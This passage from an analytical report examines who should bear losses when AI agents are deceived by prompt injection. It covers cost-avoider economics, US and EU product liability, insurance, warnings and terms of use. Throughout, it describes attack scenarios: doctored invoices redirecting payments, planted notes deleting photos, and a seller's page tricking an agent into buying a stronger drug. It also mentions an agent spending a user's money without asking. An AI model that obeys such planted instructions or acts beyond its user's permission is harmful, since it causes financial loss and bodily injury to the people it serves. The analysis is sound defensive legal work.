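In the model, the best level of care x minimises c(x) + l(x), where c is the cost of producing one unit and l is the expected accident loss per unit. Under strict liability, the seller pays for accidents whether or not it was careless. It therefore bears both costs, chooses the best level of care and raises its price to cover the losses that remain. In the invoice example, the price would rise by 96p a year per user, not counting false alarms.

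If customers know how dangerous each seller is, they avoid the dangerous ones, so the liability rule generally makes no difference. If they know only the average danger, sellers who face no liability take too little care. Shavell's example is a restaurant that cleans its kitchen more thoroughly than others but cannot charge more for its meals if diners cannot tell. People choosing an agent have a similar problem, because developers test for prompt injection in different ways and some publish very little.

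Shavell found that if customers misjudge the average danger, only strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence gives the best result. Under that defence, the seller does not have to compensate careless customers. Without it, customers recover their losses however they behave, so they have no motive to take care.

How much this matters in practice is less certain. Calabresi claimed that workers' compensation, which pays injured workers regardless of fault, greatly reduced workplace accidents. Posner replied that it was unclear whether the scheme made any systematic difference, and that it may have increased injuries by making workers less careful. Even with full refunds, users of agents would have some reason to be careful, because claiming a refund takes time and the real supplier still has to be paid.

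In the invoice example, if full refunds made users so careless that attacks succeeded twice as often, losses from attacks that got past the builder's check would rise from £36,000 to £72,000. The total cost, excluding the cost of false alarms, would be £132,000, which is still less than the cost of doing nothing. Careless use is therefore a better reason to add a defence against it than to leave users with the whole loss.

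That defence is incomplete because it governs how carefully people use a product but not how often. In Shavell's example, the owner of a power mower might mow carefully but too often, since the seller pays for any accident. An agent sold for a flat monthly fee creates the same problem, because the user pays nothing extra to give it another thousand invoices. A fee per payment could include the expected loss and would give users a reason to think about which payments to delegate.

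### The case for the builder, and its weak points

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that developers can often prevent harm from agents at the lowest cost because they control the system's design, training data and safety protocols, while users usually lack both the expertise and the control. The full case for builder responsibility has three premises, any of which could be false.

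If the builder sees attacks across all its users, the first doctored invoice that someone reports can help it protect everyone else. But the builder knows little about what users want or how much they can afford to lose. The owner of a microbusiness may have been told by phone about a supplier's new bank account, and a £900 loss might be trivial to one business but force another to close.

This objection limits what the builder should decide alone, but the builder can still design the agent to ask the user. Haykel describes how, in February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without asking permission. Nobody had deceived the agent. The reporter had logged it into a grocery account, and only he knew whether he wanted the eggs, but OpenAI had built the safeguard that should have made Operator ask him.

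One repair by the builder protects only the people who use that builder's agent, although the case also relies on it protecting everyone. Another party may be able to protect more people at lower cost. A shop that deletes a planted review protects its visitors whichever agent they use. An airline that pre-ticks an insurance box is plainly the cheapest cost avoider, since it can untick the box at almost no cost. A bank that questions first payments to unfamiliar accounts protects its customers whether or not they use an agent.

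Calabresi notes that bankruptcy law puts losses on lenders partly so that they will raise the alarm early. Banks could play a similar role in payment fraud, because they see accounts receiving money from many victims. But a bank that doesn't see the invoice would miss evidence that the builder's software could find. For doctored invoices, the cheapest arrangement may well be for both the bank and the builder to run checks.

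The remaining premise is that the builder can spread the losses across its customers by raising its price. An extra 96p a year is easier to bear than a one-in-five-hundred chance of losing £900. But a volunteer who publishes a free agent has no price to raise and often cannot see how people use it. A small company may go bankrupt before paying its first large judgment. Liability gives such builders little extra reason to take care once the possible loss exceeds everything they own, and their victims may recover nothing. If a business installs a free agent and sells it to others as a service, that business is a more plausible party to hold liable, since it has customers and can raise its price.

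Despite these objections, there is a strong case for holding the builder responsible for harm from hidden text and changed bank details, where it has the relevant information and can act at low cost. In cases involving dark patterns or free software, the objections are reason to place much of the responsibility elsewhere.

### Responsibility without a cost comparison

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) divides responsibility without comparing costs. It relies on Promise Theory, which describes how independent parties cooperate and holds that each can make promises only about its own behaviour. Under what Burgess calls the Downstream Principle, recipients are responsible for accepting what a supplier offers, because nobody can force them to accept it.

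An agent receives recommendations from a language model and results from its tools, and decides what to do with both. If a tool returns a deceptive result, Burgess holds that the agent is responsible for rejecting it. The agent also has the "ultimate responsibility to shield the end user from harm" and must fix any problems involving third parties. The user has the final responsibility for choosing to use the whole service.

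On this account, users remain responsible for their decision to delegate, and a builder cannot excuse its agent by blaming a dishonest web page. An agent has no money, so someone else has to answer for it. Burgess gives ultimate responsibility to the agent's owner, who could be the company that built it or the business that runs it. He accepts that terms of use can make the user responsible for safe use, except for serious bugs, though he observes that people often agree to them with little thought. A builder could therefore use well-drafted terms to avoid much of the duty to protect its users.

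The Downstream Principle also does not account for the cost of checking. If it made all 100,000 users in the invoice example answerable for what they accept, they could spend £300,000 on checks to prevent £162,000 of losses. The principle helps trace what went wrong by identifying who had the chance to refuse, but someone earlier in the chain may be able to prevent the harm for less.

### Paying for what remains

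The builder's check in the example still leaves 40 users with £36,000 of losses, which neither side can prevent cheaply with current methods. Who bears these losses has less effect on the precautions taken today, but a builder that pays for them has more reason to develop better ones.

Under a negligence rule, a builder that ran the check counts as careful, so the 40 users bear their own losses. Under strict liability, the builder refunds them and adds 36p to everyone's annual price. Strict liability also avoids an argument about fault, which can easily cost more than £900. Calabresi similarly argues that where injurers are usually at fault but proof is expensive, it may be cheaper to charge them from the start and make exceptions. Haykel suggests a middle course for claims about agents. If a victim shows that the agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice,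 the court would presume the developer liable unless the developer could prove otherwise.

A safe harbour, by contrast, protects companies from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. Haykel describes two bills as they stood in August 2025. California's SB 813 would have let private organisations audit and certify developers, and certified developers would have had a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. If developers published detailed documentation, the federal RISE Act would have protected them when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, used their systems. The professionals would have been responsible for any errors.

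Safe harbours may reduce the number of successful attacks, but they leave victims to bear more of the losses from those that still succeed. Haykel also worries that certifiers would compete for developers' fees by being lenient, and that audits could go out of date within weeks. One compromise would protect developers only from their own customers' claims and let bystanders sue, but this would not help the owner of the microbusiness, who is a customer. A cap on damages would help the owner more, since the developer would still pay something.

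No-fault funds pay victims regardless of who was to blame. Haykel's examples include the US vaccine injury programme, which has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s, and the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which can pay first and then recover the money from the responsible company. Haykel suggests a trial fund for financial agents that would cover unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount.

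A fund would suit small losses, but its charges are hard to set. Suppose half the market uses agents with the check, which lose 36p per user a year, and half uses agents without it, which lose £1.80. A fund that charged all builders the same rate would need £1.08 per user. The safer builders would leave if they could, and the charge for the rest would rise to £1.80. Economists call this adverse selection. Compulsory membership would stop them leaving, but a flat charge would still give builders no reason to install the check. The fund would have to charge riskier builders more, and Haykel notes that the data needed to do this is scarce.

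Private insurers have the same shortage of data, and some are withdrawing cover. Ordinary business policies used to cover many AI losses because they did not mention AI, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI". According to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, that began to change in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Most US general liability insurers base their policies on the office's standard forms. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" any system that learned from data and can create content or responses, which includes almost any agent built on a language model.

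These exclusions probably matter less for doctored invoices than they appear to, because money sent to a fraudster is not usually an injury or property damage. The insurer Berkley has a wider exclusion for other policies, including errors and omissions cover, which pays when a client sues a business over its professional mistakes. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that this exclusion applies to any use or development of AI, so it could leave a builder uninsured against its users' claims. In July, nobody knew how many insurers would adopt the standard exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in the article, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would instead cover the risk for a higher premium.

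Cyber insurance looks more promising. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found in August that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their policies apply to AI rather than excluding it. But most of these policies assume a security event, such as unauthorised access. The invoice case involves a fraudster, but the agent uses access the owner deliberately gave it, so a policy that requires unauthorised access might not pay.

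Insurers also fear that many claims will arrive at once. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system on a production line, which could turn one bad unit into thousands of identical claims. In the invoice example, the expected loss without any checks is £180,000 a year. If one well-made email deceived a tenth of the users' agents, the loss would be £9 million, fifty times as much. A builder that had raised its price by 96p could not pay that, so builders' ability to spread losses depends partly on whether they can get insurance against a very bad year.

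Some companies are trying to sell prevention and insurance together. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, had just raised $10 million, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Such an insurer would pay for the attacks it missed, but like the builder, it would have to be careful about false alarms, because its customers would bear the cost of every legitimate payment it blocked.

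## When a deceived agent counts as a defective product

Even if a builder could have prevented a loss more cheaply than anyone else, the user needs a legal claim to make it pay. The obvious one is product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods. In both the United States and the European Union, this law could apply to some deceived agents, but it covers physical injury and property damage much better than financial loss.

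### How American courts test a design

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, list three kinds of defect: in design, in manufacture, and in instructions or warnings. A manufacturing defect affects only the units that were made wrong, such as a cracked bottle, while a design defect affects every unit. Design is the better fit for an agent that may ignore a planted instruction one day and obey it the next. This inconsistency looks a little like a manufacturing defect, but every user gets the same software, and its unreliability comes from how it works.

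Strict liability depends on the product, not the maker's care. But Gabison and Xian note that it comes close to negligence in design cases, because courts judge a design partly by considering the alternatives. States differ in how they judge designs, but most use one or both of two tests.

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. People who let an agent pay their bills presumably don't expect it to pay a stranger because of instructions in an email. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court confined the test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. The court found that how a car's wheel should behave in a particular crash was too technical for the test. A builder could similarly argue that ordinary people have no idea how a language model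 should treat hidden text. The test also protects users less once they know that agents often fall for scams, because they can then hardly expect an agent not to.

The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. It is close to the Hand formula, applied to a design. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out an influential version in 1998. Under that version, the claimant must normally show that there was a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible change that would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

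The check on new bank details is a good candidate for a reasonable alternative design, because it can cost much less than the losses it prevents. But the builder could deny that it was reasonable if false alarms cost as much as the check saved. The best evidence about false alarms would be in the builder's own records.

A claimant would find it harder to argue that the builder should have used a more resistant model. StakeBench showed that the same change of model can make a large difference in one agent and almost none in another, so the claimant would have to test that model inside the product that failed.

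A specific missing safeguard is easier to prove. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects plaintiffs to point to weak guardrails, to risky actions that an agent could take without a person's approval, or to a builder's failure to test for misuse it could have foreseen.

### Whether an agent is a product

The American Law Institute's definition of a product starts from tangible property. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) reports that courts often refuse to treat software as a product because it provides only information and recommendations. It cites *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the information in the book was not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one.

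*Garcia v. Character Technologies* has weakened the barrier to product liability claims. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself sued the company behind a chatbot he had used heavily. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss her product liability claim. Mukherjee and Chang explain that the court distinguished between the chatbot's expressive content and its functional design. The court did not decide whether the design was defective. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeal court is unlikely to review the ruling.

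Mukherjee and Chang suspect that *Garcia* may not help much with purely functional agents, which lack the humanlike features at issue there. But the distinction between content and design seems to suit such agents rather well. A missing check on bank details is a matter of design, and a bank transfer does not express an idea. A chatbot's recommendation of a fake shop looks more like content, so a shopper who followed it would probably have a weaker claim than one whose agent bought from the shop.

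Gabison and Xian argue that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous, and that negligence may then suit them better than strict liability. They also report the opposing view, that strict liability is appropriate because agents are opaque and users can rarely detect or repair their flaws. The comparison with a mass-produced product seems stronger for an agent sold to thousands of people on identical terms than for one tailored to a single client's accounts department, whose builder is more like a contractor.

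A claimant can sue for negligence whether or not an agent counts as a product, which makes the classification less important. Frankfurt Kurnit thinks negligence claims may come to dominate, partly because the standard of care can rise as industry practice improves. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's design, but that case concerns allegedly addictive and unreliable chatbots. No American appeals court appears to have decided whether an agent that acts for its user is a product.

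### When the deceiver's crime excuses the builder

A builder will also argue that the fraudster caused the loss. American courts sometimes treat a third party's crime as a superseding cause, which breaks the chain of causation between an earlier fault and the harm. In *Stahlecker v. Ford Motor Co.* (2003), a tyre failed and left a young woman stranded at night in Nebraska, where a man abducted and killed her. Her parents sued the makers of the car and the tyre, but the Nebraska Supreme Court held that the murder broke the chain of causation, even if the tyre was defective.

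The result is different when the crime is the danger the defendant had to guard against. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue Apartment Corp.* (1970), a federal appeals court held a Washington landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway. The landlord had let security lapse despite a series of crimes in the building.

An agent's builder seems closer to a landlord, who can be responsible for protecting tenants from foreseeable crime, than to a tyre maker, whose product isn't meant to protect drivers from murderers. An agent that reads strangers' emails has to cope with attempts to deceive it. Builders would also struggle to argue that prompt injection was unforeseeable, because model developers publish success rates for it.

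A product is not defective just because a crime involving it was foreseeable. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a woman died after someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules. The manufacturer knew about the danger from earlier poisonings, but it had used three tamper-resistant features, and the judge did not require packaging that would stop every poisoner. An agent builder with several good defences could make the same argument about the attacks that still get through.

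Cases about hackable devices have so far revealed little about liability after a real attack. In 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it. Owners then sued the manufacturer, but none of their cars had been hacked, so they claimed that they had overpaid. In *Flynn v. FCA US* (2022), the Seventh Circuit held that they had not produced enough evidence of that loss to bring the case.

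*Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) is more useful, although it concerned an insecure computer system rather than a product. Thieves stole the records of about 62,000 employees from a Pennsylvania hospital group and used some of them to file false tax returns. The state's Supreme Court let the employees' negligence claim proceed. It held that the thieves' crime did not remove the employer's duty, since the employer's alleged carelessness had created the opportunity for the crime.

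Mukherjee and Chang are concerned about another break in the chain of responsibility, at the agent itself. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction and the developer supplied a general-purpose tool, so both can say they did not foresee what the agent would do. California's AB 316, as Frankfurt Kurnit describes it, rules out the crudest form of this defence, but a claimant still has to show who was at fault.

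Mukherjee and Chang propose a framework for organising the evidence without making the agent a legal person. A court would use the agent's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then use a causal graph to trace the harm through the agent to the people who built, adapted, deployed and used it, and to help divide the blame among them.

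One example is a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and fled, and the impact threw her into the path of a self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car had tracked her, but after hitting her it misread the collision and pulled over, dragging her along the road. The first driver's crime put her in front of the car, but Cruise's software caused the dragging. Similarly, when a fraudster emails false bank details to an agent, the builder's design is what allows the agent to use them without a check.

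The graph makes it harder to overlook a contributor, but a court still has to decide how much each one matters. Mukherjee and Chang may also overstate how hard it is to foresee harm from deception. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and a builder knows that some emails will fool its agent even if it cannot predict which ones.

### When the user has lost only money

Even a user with good evidence of a defect will usually lose a product liability claim if the only loss is money. Many US states follow the economic loss rule, which bars recovery in tort (the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract) for a financial loss that did not come from injury or damage to property other than the product itself. The buyer has to rely on a contract or warranty instead.

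In *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965), a man bought a truck for his haulage business, and it bounced violently. He recovered his payments and lost profits because the maker had given him a warranty, but the California Supreme Court said strict liability did not cover such losses. The US Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about defective ship turbines.

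The usual justification is that buyers and sellers can divide financial risks in their contract and set the price to match. A maker also cannot easily predict how much money each customer might lose. This makes sense for two companies negotiating over a turbine, but less so for a microbusiness owner who subscribes to an agent on standard terms and cannot negotiate a better warranty.

The rule also gives the builder less reason to prevent harm. In the invoice example, the builder is the cheapest cost avoider, but the losses are all financial, so a court might dismiss the claim without comparing the cost of the check with the losses it would prevent.

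The owner could argue that the missing £900 was itself property. Banks made a related argument after hackers stole data about cards they had issued from the retailer TJX, claiming a property interest in the data when they sued over the cost of the resulting fraud. In 2009 the First Circuit, applying Massachusetts law, accepted that data could have value but upheld the dismissal of the negligence claim because nobody had physically destroyed any property.

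Some states are more willing to allow claims for purely financial losses. In *Dittman*, the Pennsylvania court allowed one because the employer, UPMC, had a duty to protect its employees' data that existed independently of any contract. A builder whose agent has access to a bank account might owe a similar duty. But UPMC's employees had to hand over their data to get a job, whereas users choose their agents and agree to terms, so a court could decide that the contract governs.

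### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September, would remove the obstacle. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause, which it defines to include "financial or reputational injury".

Claimants could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The last ground is strict liability, so the developer would be liable even if it had taken all possible care. For defective design, claimants would have to prove there was a reasonable alternative unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The drafting links this requirement to careless design, so it is unclear whether it would also apply to strict liability claims.

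The bill would count both the model developer and the agent builder as "developers", and anyone who uses an AI system, even an ordinary customer, as a "deployer". Deployers would normally be liable only if they had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. But they could also be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, so a business could be liable for harm its agent did to someone else. Contract terms that waived rights or unreasonably limited liability would be unenforceable.

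The bill has two gaps that matter for deceived agents. It does not specify when a third party's crime breaks the chain of causation, so courts would have to decide whether the defect was a "proximate cause" of the harm. It also gives individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general the right to sue, so a sole trader who lost £900 could sue but an incorporated microbusiness might not be able to, even though the bill's headings refer to "harm to business or consumer".

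Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after enactment even if the harm came earlier, which could prompt objections about fairness and due process. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

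BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* page shows the bill in committee since the day it was introduced, with no later step. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. The RISE Act takes nearly the opposite approach, with a safe harbour for developers.

### What the European directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 product liability law, broadens the definition of a product but still excludes most purely financial losses. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 onwards. A correction in May made this start date one day earlier than in the original text.

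Agents already on the market stay under the old law for now. But a substantial modification counts as a new release, even if it comes from a software update or an AI system's continued learning. If a builder lets an email assistant make payments, and this was not foreseen in the original risk assessment, the assistant could well come under the new rules. A routine security patch probably would not bring it under them.

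Article 4 lists software as a product. Under the recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles, this includes software accessed through the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Information alone is not a product. The European Union's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2021, when it held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's recommendation of a fake shop may raise the same difficulty in Europe as it does under *Garcia*.

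A company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. If a defective model makes the agent defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the agent builder or the model developer, provided the builder put the model in the product or agreed to its inclusion. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative can also be liable. Volunteers who release free and open-source software non-commercially are exempt, but a company that builds their software into a commercial agent is liable for its defects.

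Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer expectations test, except that courts consider what the public at large is entitled to expect rather than what people actually expect. So a builder could not defend an agent merely by showing that everyone knows agents are easy to deceive. Claimants do not have to prove a reasonable alternative design, though evidence of one would surely help.

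When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider foreseeable use, the effects of connected products, any ability to keep learning, and cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. The recitals add that a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, and that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm. But a product is not defective just because a better one exists. This gives some protection to a builder whose agent resists fewer attacks than its best rival, but less if the agent lacks an ordinary safeguard.

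Manufacturers can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence looks weak for prompt injection because developers have known about it for years, and the defence does not cover a discoverable defect even if no one could fix it. Manufacturers also remain responsible for failing to provide security updates while they control the software.

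### Proof and the deceiver's part

Claimants must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Once a claim is plausible, though, the court can order the builder to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. If the builder refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

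The last presumption may be hard to use against a deceived agent. An agent that emptied a folder with no prompting would have obviously malfunctioned. But if a planted message told it to, the builder could reply that the agent was following what looked like an instruction. The claimant might do better with Article 10(4), under which a court presumes a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The recitals cite the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity. The builder can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

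Article 13 largely resolves the problem of the third party's crime. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same. One recital gives the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. A builder could not pay the injured person less because a fraudster was also to blame, though it could try to recover the money from the fraudster. The claimant must still show that the agent was defective, so builders are not liable for every successful attack. A court can reduce the award if the injured person was also at fault, but a builder cannot use a contract to reduce it.

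### Which losses count in Europe

The directive covers losses from death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; from damage to property; and from the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used exclusively for professional purposes, and to data used even partly for professional purposes. Only natural persons can be the injured party, so a company cannot claim for its own losses.

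Under Recital 24, "pure economic loss" does not by itself create liability. A financial loss counts if it results from covered damage, such as income lost because of an injury. Money sent to a fraudster does not result from any such damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French AI trade press, likewise concludes that companies that sell agents under their own brand become liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

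Victims can still use national contract or negligence law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made some fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission withdrew the proposal last year as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In an October debate, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while centre-right members objected to more regulation.

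### Which countries are ready

The EU's Product Liability Directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

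Germany has since caught up. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, reported that parliament had scheduled the final vote for 8 October, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that week that the law had passed. Austria is late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

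The delay matters because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. An Austrian court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but it could not apply the missing statute. The rules will also differ somewhat between countries that meet the deadline. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, and that proposals in Finland and Sweden may make it easier for claimants to rely on the presumptions about complex products.

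### The planted invoice

Suppose the microbusiness owner's agent obeys a doctored invoice and sends £900 to a fraudster. In the United States, the owner could make a reasonable case that the design was defective, since the builder could have added a check on new bank details. The fraud would probably not break the chain of causation, because such a check should prevent it. But in many states the economic loss rule would bar the claim because the owner lost only money, leaving the owner to rely on the contract and any rights against the bank.

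The directive would not help either, because the loss is purely financial. If the business is a company, it is also excluded because the directive compensates only natural persons. A consumer whose agent had paid a fake electricity bill from a personal account would have no claim either, since that loss is also purely financial. Britain has left the EU and is not bound by the new directive, but its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the old one, also excludes purely financial loss. Among the product liability laws and bills discussed here, only the AI LEAD Act would clearly cover the lost money.

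### The deleted family photos

Suppose instead that a user asks an agent to tidy an online folder, and a planted note in a shared document gets it to delete ten years of family photos. A claim under American law would depend partly on whether the court regards digital photos as property, which is unsettled. Even if it does, the award might be small, because courts usually value property at its market price and often refuse to compensate for sentimental value.

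The European claim is much stronger, because the directive expressly covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. The old law also made claimants bear the first €500 of property damage, but Januschewsky notes that this threshold is being removed. If the agent was defective, the builder would have to pay for recovering the photos.

If the user had a free backup, they would have no material loss to compensate. If the photos could not be recovered, compensation for their sentimental value would depend on national law. A wedding photographer who also used some of the pictures in advertising would lose protection for those files. If the agent had leaked the photos instead of deleting them, the user would have to rely on data protection law, because a leak does not count as destruction or corruption under the directive.

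### The wrong medicine

Finally, suppose a user asks an agent to reorder a regular medicine. A dishonest seller's page tricks the agent into buying a much stronger drug, and the user takes it and ends up in hospital. In the United States, the economic loss rule no longer bars the claim, because the user has been injured. The user could propose a cheap alternative design, in which the agent compares the drug's name and strength with the previous order and asks the user about any difference.

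The builder might still argue that an agent is not a product, or that the seller's deception was an unforeseeable crime. The second argument looks weak if the agent was designed to buy from strangers. A better defence would be to argue that the user should have read the label, which could reduce the damages under comparative fault.

In the EU, the directive would cover medical costs and lost income, and the seller's deception would not reduce the builder's liability to the user. The public may also be entitled to expect more of an agent that buys medicine than of one that buys shoes, since under the directive's recitals safety expectations are higher for products that pose an especially high risk of injury. But if the user notices the wrong label and throws the pills away, the same flaw has caused only the loss of what the pills cost, and neither American strict liability nor the European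 directive would normally provide a claim.

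## Warnings, terms of use and the user's own fault

Even when an agent is defective, its builder may not have to pay for all the harm. The builder can argue that it warned the user, that the user accepted the risk in the contract, or that the user was careless. Each argument needs different evidence, because a user who clicks "I agree" may be bound by a contract without having been careless.

### What a warning has to do

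In American law, a product can be defective because it lacks reasonable warnings about a foreseeable danger. A good warning reaches the person who will use the product and describes the danger well enough for them to avoid it. "AI can make mistakes" probably fails this test for an agent that pays bills, because it leaves out the risk that a stranger's email can redirect a payment.

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a help page for its browser agent, does better. It calls prompt injection the biggest risk and gives the example of invisible text that asks Claude to copy the user's bank statements into a document. It advises against using the agent to manage financial accounts, and tells users to stop a task if Claude visits unexpected sites or changes the subject. The last instruction has limited value because attacks on users in StakeBench usually did not disrupt the requested task.

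Anthropic's reassurances complicate its warning. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists "Completing instructions from emails or web content" among the actions Claude is prohibited from taking, whatever the user's settings, but a successful prompt injection makes Claude do that. Someone who read both pages would learn that the attack was possible and that Claude was prohibited from following the injected instructions. In *Love v. Wolf* (1964), a California appeals court accepted that a drug company could cancel out its printed warnings by overpromoting the drug, and users of agents might make a similar argument.

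Even a clear warning does not excuse a maker for a danger it could reasonably have designed out. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic put a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel, although a label on the tyre warned that this could kill him. The tyre exploded and injured him. The Texas Supreme Court upheld his compensation because the manufacturer could have used a safer design, as some competitors did. A builder that could easily check new bank details would therefore gain little legal protection from telling users to check them. Under the European directive's recitals, too, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

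### Whether warnings change behaviour

Browser makers have studied this question for much longer than agent builders have. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people, and 97 percent fell for at least one. When the browser interrupted them with a warning, 79 percent heeded it. Only one person heeded a passive warning, which appeared without blocking the page.

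*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million warnings shown to real users of Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a site's encryption certificate, they continued past a third in Firefox and 70.2 percent in Chrome. The two browsers' users may have differed, but a gap that large suggests that a warning's design strongly affects whether users heed it.

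Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning and made the safe option more prominent. Felt and colleagues (2015) reported in *Improving SSL Warnings* that people still mostly misunderstood the warning, but nearly 30 percent more users chose the safe option. This makes fault harder to judge, because whether users behave carefully depends partly on how the builder designs the warning.

People pay far less attention to terms of use. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join an invented social network. Its terms would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 98 percent missed clauses, one of which required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

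No public study appears to have examined agents' warnings on the scale of the browser research. The browser results probably overstate how well agents' warnings work, because a browser interrupts someone who is about to open a particular bad page. Many warnings about agents appear during setup or on a help page, long before anything goes wrong. An alert about a particular payment is more like a browser warning, but the user gets one only if the agent detects the problem and reports it.

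### What the terms of use say

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, have a section on agents, including a product called dots. Users must set appropriate limits, review what the agents do and monitor their own accounts. The section also states, "You are responsible for transactions made on your behalf," and requires users to report errors promptly to their bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates these duties to 30 September.

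On its help page, Anthropic tells users of its browser agent, "You remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude". This responsibility includes purchases, although the permissions guide says the agent cannot make any. Anthropic's consumer terms also make users responsible for "all Actions", and ConductAtlas quotes a further caution that these actions may not "operate as you intended".

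The builders also limit what they will pay. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside Europe and the UK, provide the service "as is" and cap the company's liability at $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. ConductAtlas' summaries, *Anthropic Consumer Terms* and *Perplexity AI Terms of Service*, describe caps of $100 or six months' fees. Someone who paid $20 a month and lost $1,200 could recover at most $240 from OpenAI, or $120 from Anthropic or Perplexity. OpenAI's terms also require arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days, and rule out class actions, though individuals can still use small claims court.

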